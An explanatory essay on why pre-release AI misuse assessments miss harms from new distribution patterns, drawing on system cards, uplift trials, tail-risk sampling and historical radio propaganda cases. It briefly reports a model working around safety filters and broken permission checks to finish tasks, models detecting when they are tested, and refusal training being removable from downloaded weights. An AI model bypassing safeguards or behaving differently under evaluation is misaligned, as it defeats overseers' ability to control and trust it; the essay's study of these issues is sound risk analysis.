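# Why pre-deployment misuse assessments miss uses that emerge from new ways of distributing AI

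## Misuse assessments, distribution and the claim at issue

Before a company releases an AI model, it usually tries to work out how people could use the model to do harm, mostly by testing what the model can do. How people get access to the model is a separate matter. For example, Meta offers its large language model Llama 3.1 405B for download. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running it on your own hardware requires at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Hosting companies also offer the model, and one charges $5 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $16 per million tokens of output. The model can write the same things either way, but far more people can afford to use it through a hosting company.

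Many harmful uses of AI, and many good ones, have appeared when people gained access to an existing capability in a new way. AI risk researchers disagree about whether pre-release assessments are bound to miss such uses.

In a pre-deployment misuse assessment, a developer judges before release how people could use an AI system to cause harm, and how likely and how bad that harm would be. The assessment normally starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and with what result. The developer then tests the system. In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to draw harmful behaviour out of the system. Other tests measure uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with the model than with the tools already available. Many developers have also announced capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they will add safeguards or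 withhold a model. They report their tests and safeguards for a released model in a system card.

Capability means what a model can do when a competent person uses it, regardless of who has access to it. A distribution pattern is how that capability reaches people: who can use it, at what cost, through what interface, and how widely its output spreads. A developer may host the model and let other people's software call it through an interface called an API. The model may have open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. It may also drive an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

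The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a model as the program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system as one or more models combined with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. A developer can therefore change the system a great deal without changing the model.

### Release and access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six options for releasing a model, based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. Arguments about release often assume only two, open and closed.

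| Level | What outsiders get | Example at first release | Control left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and chosen samples | Google's Imagen | Complete |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Can study misuse between stages |
| Hosted | A web page or chat bot that runs on the developer's servers | Midjourney | Can revoke access |
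| API | A way to call the model from their own software, sometimes to fine-tune it | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Can track users and limit their requests |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B | Little, once people hold copies |
| Fully open | Every component | BLOOM | Little |

Openness helps outside researchers study and audit a system and spreads power beyond a few large companies, but it also makes misuse harder to control. A system can move along the gradient after its release. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for example, went from a hosted page to an API seven months later. Some steps matter more than others. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the point where weights become public, because the developer can then no longer update filters, cut off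 accounts or shut the system down.

The gradient describes what a developer has made available, but not whether people can use it. Solaiman and colleagues later called this second question "access" and divided it along three axes.

Resourcing covers money and hardware. The Llama prices are one example, and compression is another. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into versions small enough to run on a personal computer.

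Technical usability is about how much skill a person needs to use a system. A chat window removes most of that need, both for subject experts and for malicious people with little computer knowledge.

Utility covers what people can do with a system once they have access, including the languages and media it supports and the length of text it can handle. Llama 3.1 officially supports eight languages and DeepSeek v3 supports dozens. Each added language brings in new users, including attackers in places where there may be little monitoring. Utility overlaps with capability, since a model that handles Thai well can do something that a model with poor Thai can't. Cost and ease of use are clearer examples of distribution.

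Solaiman and colleagues also treat the spread of a model's output as a separate issue, because AI-written disinformation has only as much effect as its distribution allows.

### Where distribution enters the sum

A rough formula, made up here for sorting cases, separates the things that can change:

expected harm = people with access × share who try × chance that an attempt works × people affected by each success × damage to each

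Suppose a model can make a convincing fake photograph of a disaster. Its developer first sells access through an API, and later a social media app adds a free button that makes the picture and posts it straight to the user's followers. The numbers below are invented, and each person who tries to make such a picture tries only once.

| Factor (invented numbers) | Paid API | Free button |
|---|---|---|
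| People with access | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who try | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Chance that an attempt works | 50% | 50% |
| People misled by each success | 20 | 100 |
| Damage to each | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Expected harm | 100 units | 10,000 units |

Ten times as many people have access, they are twice as likely to try, and each success misleads five times as many people, so the number of people misled rises a hundredfold. Nobody retrained the model, and its success rate on a test of whether it can make the picture would be 50% both before and after the change.

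Capability tests measure the chance that an attempt works. They also help estimate the damage, since the tester can see how good the output is. Distribution mainly changes how many people have access, what share of them try and how many people each success affects. It can also change the chance of success. An easy interface raises that chance for unskilled users, but a free button may attract so many of them that the average falls.

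The share of people who try is probably the hardest factor to estimate. Zhang found that risk assessments before release routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or inconsistent, and proposed that developers write down six attributes of the attacker they assume: technical sophistication, domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. That would make test results easier to interpret, but it wouldn't establish how many people fit the description or how many of them would try.

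Forecasts based on past use can also be wrong when use changes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) samples the openings of earlier conversations to estimate how a new model will behave once deployed. The paper acknowledges that new applications and third-party tools can make real traffic differ from the sample.

The formula works with averages, which are a poor guide to a harm such as an engineered pandemic, where a single success could outweigh everything else. It also applies equally to benefits. The free button multiplies harmless pictures too, so a hundredfold rise in harm doesn't by itself show that the button was a mistake.

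### Four kinds of miss

When a harmful use turns up after release, at least four different things could have happened, and they call for different remedies. Saying only that the assessment failed does not identify which of them occurred.

An assessment may miss a use because nobody imagined it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail, because the possible uses are too varied. Better tests for known dangers don't help with this kind of miss, but quick detection after release might.

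An assessment can also miss a use that someone imagined but ranked low, and there are signs that this is common. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, collected the safety evaluations they could find up to October 2023 and compared them with a list of known risks. Several risks had few tests or none. They found four evaluations of audio output and none of video, although systems that produced convincing voices already existed. A missing test is only weak evidence of low priority, because some tests are hard to build.

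A developer may also have assessed the use correctly under one distribution pattern but not reassessed it when the pattern changed, leaving the assessment out of date. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a deployment assessed under restricted access may carry different risks with more powerful tools, different users or a different institutional setting.

Finally, the developer may have known about the use and accepted it, perhaps because the benefits looked larger or because similar tools were already on the market. In that case the assessment didn't miss the use, and the dispute is about the developer's decision to accept it. From outside, however, the result looks the same as an oversight, and anyone who counts it as one will blame the tests for that decision.

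Telling these apart requires documents from before the release, since almost any misuse looks foreseeable afterwards. It also matters who foresaw the misuse, because an outside researcher's warning doesn't show that the developer had it in mind.

### The argument that safety lies outside the model

The claim at issue is that assessments centred on capability will keep missing harms that arise when an existing ability reaches people in a new way, because the tests don't measure the factors that change. Three bodies of work support this claim, each with a somewhat different argument.

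The most direct statement of the claim comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in Normal Tech in March 2024. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails people to get them to open a malicious link or file. A language model can write such an email very well, but the email is ordinary text about, say, an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer would therefore have to stop the model from writing emails at all to stop it from writing phishing emails. Disinformation works similarly, because a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

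Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They still want red teaming to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can build defences where the attacks arrive, for example in email scanners. They want outsiders to lead it, because a developer who discovers that a model is good for hacking, and can't prevent that, must then admit to releasing it knowingly. Developers therefore have a reason not to find out, which makes it harder to distinguish a use that nobody imagined from one that the developer accepted.

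Their essay fits the claim about distribution less neatly than its title suggests. If safety mostly lies outside the model, they reason, open and closed releases might not differ much in safety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distribution drives harm. They respond by estimating marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, separately for each kind of misuse. They judged the added risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without consent. Their evidence seems to me to support a narrower claim, that distribution matters a great deal for some harms and little for others.

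Weidinger and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call capability tests "critical, but insufficient" and propose three layers of evaluation. For misinformation, evaluations at the capability layer measure how often a system produces false statements. Those at the human interaction layer test whether people believe the statements, which depends on who is using the system and whether the application labels its output. Those at the systemic layer examine the effects on public knowledge and trust, some of which appear only once very many people use the system. Most of the evaluations in their survey were at the capability layer. They criticise this narrow coverage and propose testing at more layers, but do not claim that assessments must fail. They do accept that the direct effects on society may stay unknown until after deployment, so earlier assessments have to rely on forecasts and comparable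 technologies instead of direct evidence.

The oldest version of the claim is about technology in general. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what others now call the dilemma of control. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote him on what happens later in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can correct. Developers can correct a model behind an API more easily than one that people have downloaded, so on his view the choice of distribution pattern also determines how hard it will be to deal with a missed use.

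### The argument for measuring capability

The opposing view starts from the worst harms. If no ordinary person can build a biological weapon with a model's help, very few attempts will succeed, even with a billion users. Once a model raises the chance of success, the damage could be enormous even with few users. On this view, capability is the limiting factor, and a developer can test for it before anyone outside has access.

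Holden Karnofsky based a policy on this reasoning in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability, such as the ability to give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, and adds safeguards if tests show that a model has it. Developers whose models lack the capability don't have to add them. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six possible tripwires.

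Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They also cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge. The effect of filtering is in the weights, so every copy has it, however the weights are distributed. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

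Some developers consider distribution. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to test whether risks stay within its thresholds under the "target release approach", with the tools that a particular attacker might add. This answers only part of the criticism, because the promise covers the release the company has planned and not a later one, such as when another team adds a button a year later.

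Legal scholar Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* helps explain why both sides can point to good examples. Parson argues that Collingridge's dilemma is real but uneven. Societies have often managed new technologies well when they already understood how the harm comes about, as with pollutants from a new kind of factory. They have done worse when the harm depends on how people choose to use a general-purpose ability, as with smartphones. This suggests that societies would manage the risk of a weapon made from a known pathogen better than the risk of fake photographs in a social media app.

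David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but, as Zhang quotes him, "cannot show that it is safe". Even when a tripwire works, the way a model is distributed can still affect whether its safeguards hold. Karnofsky himself notes that anyone who holds a model's weights may be able to undo its training to refuse harmful requests, so a safeguard that is adequate behind an API can be useless when the model is available to download.

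There is also a dispute about whether the tests measure the right bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts of a biological attack are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. If they are right, a model could pass every test of biological knowledge and leave the chance of a successful attack almost unchanged. That would weaken the case for the tripwire, but it wouldn't support the claim about distribution. If laboratory work stops most would-be attackers, a free chatbot won't remove that obstacle unless the model can also help with it.

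## How developers test for misuse, and what the tests hold fixed

Before releasing a model, developers test, among other things, whether it can help with the practical side of a biological attack. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted people and organisations. The two have identical weights, but Fable has extra filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is a good worked example because its more than 200 pages cover most steps of a misuse assessment, from choosing which risks to test to deciding who gets which form.

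### Choosing the risks and describing the attacker

Anthropic begins with a list of dangers. Its framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and AI that greatly speeds up research in sensitive fields. The card adds cyberattacks, misuse of agents, and more everyday concerns such as child safety, self-harm and elections.

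Each catastrophic risk has a threat model, and chemical and biological weapons have two. In the first, CB-1, the attackers have a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and want to make a known weapon. In the second, CB-2, a well-resourced team wants to make a new kind of weapon and would normally have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it significantly helps the first group, and the CB-2 threshold if it can replace the specialist.

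These descriptions specify the attacker's skill and, for CB-2, the attacker's resources. Both are among the attributes Zhang wanted developers to write down.

One of the other threat models depends partly on distribution. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and hide what they are doing. The first two conditions describe how people use a system, so a model could first meet them long after release without any change to its weights.

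### Testing for dangerous biology

Anthropic ran some of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, with the training to refuse harmful requests removed. Refusals make scores misleadingly low, and the company wanted to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

The automated tests involve no human user. In two long tasks, the model designs the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a multiple-choice virology test that includes images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In another test, the model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that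 the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically.

In the red teaming, specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Some of this wide spread may come from how each chemist used the model.

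Other evidence suggests that the user matters. Reviewers found errors of scale and guessed doses, and people who knew how to challenge the model caught such mistakes more often than others did. Anthropic also asked its STEM fellows to design a harmful agent. The model contributed a lot, but the plans had large gaps, and the fellows had to draw on their own expertise to get useful answers.

Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, also ran a defensive exercise. They paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible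 without the model. Every team had the model, so this view couldn't be checked against an unaided team's results.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Teams reported significant operational problems related to particular product surfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's ability. If ability was not the cause, the exercise may have understated what the same model could do in a better product.

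### Uplift studies

In an uplift study, researchers let some people use the model, give others only the tools they would have had anyway, and measure how much better the first group does.

The clearest example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial varied access to AI and held fixed the type of user, the setting and the generation of models. It directly tested hands-on work, which a written virology test can't measure and which Narayanan and Kapoor consider one of the real obstacles to an attack.

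A trial that finds no significant difference may still have missed a real one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75 people work with AI and 75 without, and that 5% of those without it, about four people, finish the task. If AI doubled that rate, about eight people in the other group would finish, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of four. A fivefold rise, to about 19 people, would be hard to miss.

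The trial is compatible with Anthropic's decision to treat its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities. The newer models are stronger, and Anthropic describes the decision as conservative because it is hard to be sure whether a model crosses the threshold. But the automated evidence for CB-1 comes from design and knowledge tasks, not from novices working in a laboratory, so it is still uncertain how much of the model's help a novice could put into practice.

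Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want uplift studies to become standard. They object that red teaming usually stops once the model produces something harmful, without asking whether anyone could use it or could have found it by searching the web. They recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The second condition reveals whether people add anything or just pass on the model's answer. Their main measure is a ratio:

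U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A U of 1 means no uplift, and a U of 5 means people do five times as well with AI. If people can't do the task without AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. They would make each study large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold increase. They would also let developers claim a model is safe only if the data show that any effect lies within limits set in advance.

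A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5, although the second adds ten times as many successes. The ratio also leaves out the number of people with access, so a U of 1.5 might look minor in a trial but matter a great deal once a hundred million people can use the model.

Vaccaro and colleagues pay more attention to distribution than most writers on testing. They want participants to use the interface that real users will have, and they want researchers to vary training, tools, fine-tuning and repeated use where possible. Such a study could compare a chat window with an agent. But a large study can take months, and new models arrive faster than that. They therefore suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using data from older models. These predictions hold only if the relationship between scores and uplift stays the same, and a new interface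 could change it.

### Tools, agents and product features

Developers already test more than the model alone. Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests on Mythos 5.1 with and without the standing instructions it gives the model on claude.ai, its chat site. The instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests in single exchanges and longer conversations. People who build on the API write their own instructions, so the same model may not handle harmful requests as well in their products.

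Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on malicious agent tasks, both in Claude Code, its programming agent, and in a setting where the model operates a computer (*System Card*, 2026). Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped with legitimate and borderline security work most often. The tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what an ordinary customer could get an agent to do.

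Other tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Anthropic ran these separately for coding, computer use and web browsing, so it varied the product surface. It also monitored its own internal use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. This evidence comes from real work, but a company's own staff are an unusual group of users.

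Influence operations are harder to test because the harm depends on how an audience reacts. Anthropic had the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 plan and run a simulated covert campaign. The model scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company judged the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and the test no longer seemed to distinguish between strong models.

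| Test | What the testers varied | What they held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated virology tasks | Model version | Tasks and scoring, with no human user |
| Expert red teaming | Expert, field and scenario | In general, one helpful-only version with web search and research tools |
| Crop disease exercise | Specialist or generalist biologists | Scenario, 16-hour limit, an AI expert on each team |
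| Harmful requests | Length of conversation, claude.ai instructions | The testers' own set of requests |
| Malicious agent tasks, Opus 5.5 | Type of request, Claude Code or computer use | No additional production safeguards |
| Influence campaign | Model version | A simulated audience |
| Prompt injection | Coding, computer use or browsing | Attacks that the testers chose |

None of these tests varied the model's price or the number of people with access, and their output never reached the public. The developer considers those factors later, if at all, when deciding how to release the model.

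### From thresholds to a release decision

After testing, the developer must use considerable judgement to compare the results with its thresholds. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 because it produces few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and often makes mistakes that only experts catch. No single score determined this conclusion. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz agreed, but he wanted to know what number would have led to a different one. He also doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

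Outside testers provide a partial check. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had API access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release. It tested whether the model would speed up AI research. It did not test for misuse or try to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds (METR, 2026).

Anthropic then applies safeguards to models that it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, including filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the weights. It judges the remaining risk of catastrophe from known weapons to be low but not negligible.

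The release decision is then largely about distribution. Anthropic gave the public the filtered Fable 5.1 and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. It also put Mythos 5.1 inside Claude Security, which scans software for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review, and made that product available to all its enterprise customers. So one set of weights reached three groups with different permissions. A developer that does this is plainly thinking about who can use a capability and through what interface.

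Those arrangements can change quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut the number of biology requests blocked on an earlier model by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology. Prices also change. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), that model matches Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than the previous Opus. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than for the 5.1 models and an expansion of the vetting programmes.

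Anthropic reassesses often, because it publishes a system card with every model and released three sets of models in the ten weeks from 1 September. But a price cut or a new app for an old model doesn't automatically lead to a new card. The company's periodic risk reports could assess such changes, because they cover all its models and safeguards together. The August 2026 report covers the situation up to 15 July.

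### From test results to real use

In *The PPOu Framework* (2024), Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry proposed organising evidence about malicious use into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful thing, performance is how well it does it, and observed use is whether people use it that way. Red teaming and capability tests provide evidence on the first two. Before a model is released, evidence on the third can only come from earlier or similar systems.

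The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes a related problem, which it calls the evaluation gap, in which a system's performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. This is partly because models have become better at telling when they are being tested.

Tests can also miss harmful answers that are rare, because a test may put each question to a model only once or a few times, while the public sends billions of queries a day. If a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, a million queries will produce one on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports how five fairly small open models responded to 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it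 gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. Few people would pay for 10,000 attempts, but a free service lets them try repeatedly without paying.

Taking thousands of samples for every question is expensive for testers too, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from this unsafe version, and then correct for the alteration:

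estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of answers, and h(x) is 1 if a judging model classifies answer x as harmful and 0 if it doesn't. The original model would write answer x with probability p(x), and the unsafe version would write it with probability q(x). Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that the original model is a thousandth as likely to write each of them. The estimated risk is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition to reach similar estimates, but it requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

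Wording turned out to matter enormously. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully. The worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised the chance to 19%. A result for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will get, and Angell and colleagues go on to estimate the risk for a whole population of queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is no higher than some level τ, then

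chance that at least one of n queries exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one query in 10,000 exceeds the level, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 1,000 queries will exceed it, and it is practically certain that at least one of 100,000 will. The formula works well for growth in use, since the developer only has to enter a larger n.

The forecast has to assume that future queries come from the same population as the ones in the test. To check their forecasts, Angell and colleagues took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, measured the risk on a random 30% of the paraphrases, and accurately predicted the risk on the rest. Nearly every request probably had paraphrases in both parts, so the "unseen" queries were mostly new wordings of familiar questions. A new distribution pattern can bring in people who ask for different things, which changes F as well as n. Angell and colleagues suggest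 that future work could model real users' queries, along with longer conversations, which their experiments did not cover.

### Looking for risks that are not on the list

All of these methods start from a harm that somebody has already identified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review by the organisation SaferAI, checked whether companies promise to look for other harms. It scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

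The criteria for identifying risks cover classifying known risks, finding unknown ones through open-ended red teaming, and modelling how a risk leads to harm. The median company scored 16% on these criteria. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 47%. Most companies scored close to zero on finding unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on set categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks and don't define a process for detecting new threats.

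These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The reviewers also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, if a company has no written process for finding new risks, outsiders have little way to tell whether it looked for any.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the purpose of red teaming is understood too narrowly. The practice began in Prussian war games, where red pieces stood for the enemy, and the US military later developed it into a way of challenging planners' assumptions. AI companies mostly apply it to finished models. The three writers would keep those tests but also red team the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea through design and deployment to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and how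 adversaries might exploit the system in use. At the design stage, it would ask how people might game the interface or rely on it too much. The team could then object to a feature such as a button that publishes a model's pictures before the feature is built.

Majumdar and colleagues base their case for whole-system red teaming on experience in cybersecurity and on systems theory, not on a trial in which it found more problems than the usual kind. A red team can also raise only the uses its members think of, which is a good reason to follow the paper's advice and include people from outside engineering. Majumdar and colleagues also accept that monitoring has to continue after release, however good the team is.

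## Radio, email and WhatsApp: old media put to new uses

People had used radio for about twenty years before it became a mass medium. Email was more than twenty years old when spam became a serious nuisance, and WhatsApp was nine when false rumours on it were followed by mob killings in India. These later uses depended on who could send a message, what it cost and how far it travelled. None of the makers did anything like a modern misuse assessment, so we can't tell from these cases what one would have missed. But researchers have measured some of what followed, which gives an idea of how much distribution can matter.

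### How radio became broadcasting

Around 1900, Guglielmo Marconi and his competitors sold radio as a telegraph without wires. An operator tapped out Morse code for a particular recipient, usually a ship or a shore station that no cable could reach. Anyone with a receiver could listen in, which engineers regarded as a defect because customers wanted privacy. Marconi promoted tuning, which lets a receiver pick out one wavelength, partly to fix this. In 1903 the magician Nevil Maskelyne showed how little tuning helped by transmitting mocking Morse messages into a London lecture hall where Marconi's colleague John Ambrose Fleming was about to demonstrate the system.

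Over the next two decades engineers learned to transmit speech and music, and receivers became cheap. An amateur could build one from a crystal, some wire and a pair of headphones. In 1920 Frank Conrad, an engineer at the electrical company Westinghouse, was playing records over the air from his garage near Pittsburgh. A local department store advertised ready-made receivers, priced from $10, to people who wanted to hear such broadcasts. Westinghouse realised it could sell receivers to the general public if there was something to listen to every evening. Its station KDKA began broadcasting that November with the results of the presidential election. By the end of 1922 the United States had more than 500 stations.

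Broadcasting made use of what had been seen as a defect of radio, that anyone with a receiver could listen. It brought news, weather forecasts and music to people who lived far from a newspaper or couldn't read one. Almost anyone could afford to listen, but very few could afford to transmit, and whoever controlled a transmitter could now reach a large part of a country at once.

### German radio before and after Hitler took office

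Germany offers an unusual test of how much that control mattered, because it changed hands suddenly while the audience stayed much the same. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared the growth of Nazi support in areas with and without access to radio. They predicted signal strength in each place and used local radio subscription figures to check how strong the signal had to be for people to listen more.

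In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government used radio to broadcast news favourable to itself, and Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his government used radio to campaign for that March's election, the last one with competing parties, and radio helped the Nazis instead.

Someone studying German radio in 1932 could have correctly concluded that it was slowing the Nazis down. That conclusion was out of date within weeks, although nobody had improved the transmitters or receivers. The government then enlarged the audience too, by introducing the "people's receiver" in August 1933. It cost 76 marks, much less than most other sets.

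The same broadcasts also affected listeners differently. As the political scientist Gordon Danning (2018) recounts in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic propaganda led to more denunciations of Jews, and more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, in places where antisemitism had historically been high, but had the opposite effect where it had been low. So even good audience figures would not have been enough to predict the harm.

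### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

The most disputed evidence about harmful broadcasting comes from Rwanda. Between April and July 1994, the Hutu-led government, its militias and many civilians killed at least 500,000 people there, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Rwanda already had a state radio station when Hutu hardliners launched another station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), in July 1993. RTLM attracted listeners with popular music, phone-in shows and gossip. During the genocide its presenters called for the extermination of the Tutsi, and sometimes gave the names and whereabouts of people to attack.

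The founders used radio this way on purpose, so asking whether they foresaw the harm makes little sense. But foreign governments had a chance to respond. In May 1994, US Department of Defense officials considered jamming the broadcasts from an aircraft and advised against it, partly because of the cost.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence the station caused. Simply comparing places with and without reception would mislead, because the founders may have put their transmitters where they expected the most support. But Rwanda is extremely hilly, and a hill between a village and a transmitter can block the signal, so neighbouring villages may differ in reception for reasons unrelated to their politics.

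He used mapping software to predict the signal in squares 90 metres across, and worked out what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM. As a measure of violence he took the number of people that local courts later prosecuted. Slightly simplified, his main equation is

log(people prosecuted in a village) = β × share of village with reception + village controls + commune effect + error

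A commune is a district of several villages, and the commune effect means he compared villages only with others in the same district. The controls include each village's distance from the transmitter, its altitude and the ruggedness of its terrain, since these affect reception and might also affect violence. If β is above zero, villages with better reception had more participants than otherwise similar neighbours.

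In the average village, reception covered 19% of the area. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 23 percentage points, was associated with 12–13% more participation. A different station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect, so the result doesn't seem to come from hills or from radio reception in general. After applying the controls, he also found no significant link between reception and other features of the villages.

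Extrapolating to the whole country gives an estimate of about 51,000 people who took part because of RTLM, roughly 10% of all those prosecuted. The station accounted for a much larger share of organised militia violence than of attacks by individuals. An estimated 6,000 people joined in militia violence because of reception in their own villages, and another 16,000 because of reception in neighbouring villages. Together they make up more than a quarter of the 77,000 people prosecuted for militia violence. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others in person.

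Much popular writing goes further and presents the radio as the main cause of the genocide. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, called the radio "akin to the voice of God". In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus tested the strong version of this claim against several kinds of evidence and rejected it.

He first examined the station's reach. The killing took place across the country, but RTLM's signal probably didn't cover all of it, and UN figures suggested that fewer than 10% of Rwandans owned a radio. He then compared the dates on which violence began in different districts with four possible maps of the station's range, and none of them fitted well. Most of the killing took place before 7 May, but most of the inflammatory broadcasts that the international criminal tribunal cited came after that date.

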